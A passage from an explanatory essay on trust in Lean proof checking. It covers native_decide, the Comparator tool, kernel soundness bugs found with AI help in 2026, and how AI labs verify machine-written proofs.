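The kernel can also run programs. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, for example, one can write a program that tests all possible divisors, prove once that its positive answers are correct, and let the kernel run it on this number. The proof is then a few lines long, even if the computation takes millions of steps. This is certified replacement within a fixed checker. It requires no new trust, because the new procedure is proved sound in Lean before it is used.

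Such a proof is short only if its length excludes the kernel's computation. No polynomial in the length of a Lean proof bounds the time Lean's kernel needs to check it, so Lean meets Cook and Reckhow's definition only if the running time counts towards the proof's length, as the universal checker's marks do. Computing in the kernel then saves at most a polynomial factor over writing out every step.

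Running a program in Lean's kernel is slow, so the `native_decide` tactic compiles the program, runs it outside the kernel and accepts the answer. *PBLean* (2026) uses this tactic to bring VeriPB proofs into Lean. It defines a checker for them, proves in Lean that the checker is sound, and then runs the checker as compiled code. Lean's own `bv_decide` tactic, which handles statements about fixed-length bit strings, does the same with a verified LRAT checker.

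Anyone who relies on a `native_decide` proof has to trust Lean's compiler. Library authors can tell Lean to replace a function with a faster version when it compiles a program, and Lean does not prove that the two versions agree. If they differ, `native_decide` can prove a false statement. Through version 4.28, every `native_decide` proof depended on the same axiom, that the compiler is trustworthy. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each computation, so a list of a theorem's axioms shows which results came from compiled code.

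### Checking Lean proofs again

Lean's ordinary interface is not designed to detect deliberate deception. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example that redefines "+" on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is right to accept this, since 1 · 0 = 0, but the displayed theorem is misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a more serious case, in which a fault outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up strings, lets Lean display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

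Lean's manual counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. For these it recommends Comparator, a tool that Reservoir's *Comparator*, its page in Lean's package registry, describes in detail. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the prover supplies a second file with the theorem and its proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result.
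2. It confirms that the theorem and all the definitions its statement uses are the same in both.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Its example configuration lists the three standard ones.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, also through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

Step 2 defeats the redefinition of "+", and step 3 excludes `native_decide` unless the user permits its axioms.

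By November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 kernels and variants, including one written in COBOL. Its largest valid test is a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes of processor time, nanoda in 16.0 minutes, and the fastest entry in 63 seconds. On one small test, the fastest entry is more than 11,000 times faster than the official kernel. A faster checker can therefore save a lot of time without changing what counts as a proof.

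### Kernel bugs in 2026

Independent kernels matter because Lean's official kernel has contained errors. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a kernel written in Lean with a partial proof of its correctness, helped uncover one soundness bug. People using AI systems found several more in the summer of 2026.

On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect Comparator.

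Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes a second, more serious bug in an article quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It relied on a type parameter that disappeared before the kernel checked it, so an ill-formed expression could go unnoticed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced this to a short proof of "false" and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Comparator did not protect against the bug when it used only the official kernel. The week-old version of nanoda that Kumar used also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug already fixed in nanoda's current version.

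Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list both fixes and three more fixes for soundness problems, one of which also affected Comparator. The notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, list another three problems that AI-based testing found. In one further case, Lean's kernel and Nanoda both accepted the same false proof, although the developers believe that Lean4Lean's kernel would not have. According to Lean's notes, the cause was a mistake in deciding whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not allow data to be extracted from a proof. The faulty test allowed this, which led to a contradiction.

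A checker with such a bug is unsound, so it is not a proof system, and results about optimality do not apply to it. The bugs are also a practical reason not to keep a checker fixed forever, whatever the answer to the conjecture. Most of the fixes add a missing test, which makes the kernel accept fewer proofs and requires no trust in new axioms.

### How laboratories check AI-written proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of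 a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI warns that results without a formalisation may contain errors.

An earlier OpenAI release shows which axioms such a check can allow. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI writes that it helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company noze examined the files and found that the ten main ones have no gaps, do not use `native_decide` and declare only the three standard axioms. The release also includes files that let anyone repeat the check with Comparator. As noze points out, a person still has to confirm that each Lean statement expresses the conjecture in the manuscript's title.

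Axiom, a start-up that develops AI systems for mathematics, publishes journal papers with Lean proofs written by its system AxiomProver (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Its checking tool, documented in Axiom's *verify proof*, can permit `native_decide` by accepting all axioms whose names match a pattern. Axiom advises against this for untrusted code, because an attacker could give a false axiom a matching name. It also offers Comparator, which is slower and more thorough. SafeVerify, which Reservoir lists under the account of the AI company Mistral, checks that theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

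For AI-written proofs, these tools tend to be stricter than ordinary Lean. They give up the speed of `native_decide` so that less code has to be trusted. This has not prevented large formalisations. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports OpenAI's statement that its agents worked for about 88 hours on their proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

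### What each extension gained and what it requires

This history is not evidence for or against the conjecture that no optimal proof system exists. The repeated changes to SAT certificates show only that resolution was not optimal, which Haken had already proved, and that people value improvements far smaller than those the conjecture is about. The fact that Lean's users manage with three axioms doesn't suggest that Lean is optimal, since they choose theorems because they find them interesting, not because of how long the proofs are.

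In the table's examples, an older checker can verify an extension only if it can check a general proof that the extension is sound. SAT certificate checkers cannot do this because they check individual sets of clauses, so a mathematical argument outside the checker has to justify a new SAT format.

| Extension | What it shortens | Can the older checker verify that it is sound? | What is newly trusted |
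|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution to DRAT | Proofs, for some formulas by more than a polynomial | No, but weak arithmetic proves it | The new rule and its checker |
| DRAT to LRAT | Checking time; the files become longer | Not in general, but it can check each proof once the hints are deleted | Nothing beyond a simpler checker |
| DRAT to VeriPB without dominance | Proofs that involve counting or parity, by at most a polynomial | No, but weak arithmetic proves it | A more complicated checker, or HOL4 and CakeML if CakePB is used |
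| VeriPB's dominance rule | Proofs that use symmetry, possibly by more than a polynomial | No, and S^1_2 is not known to prove it | The new rule and its checker, or HOL4 and CakeML |
| Verified procedures run in Lean's kernel | Written proofs; by at most a polynomial if running time counts | Yes | Nothing |
| `native_decide` | Checking time | No, the result becomes an axiom | Lean's compiler and any replacement code |
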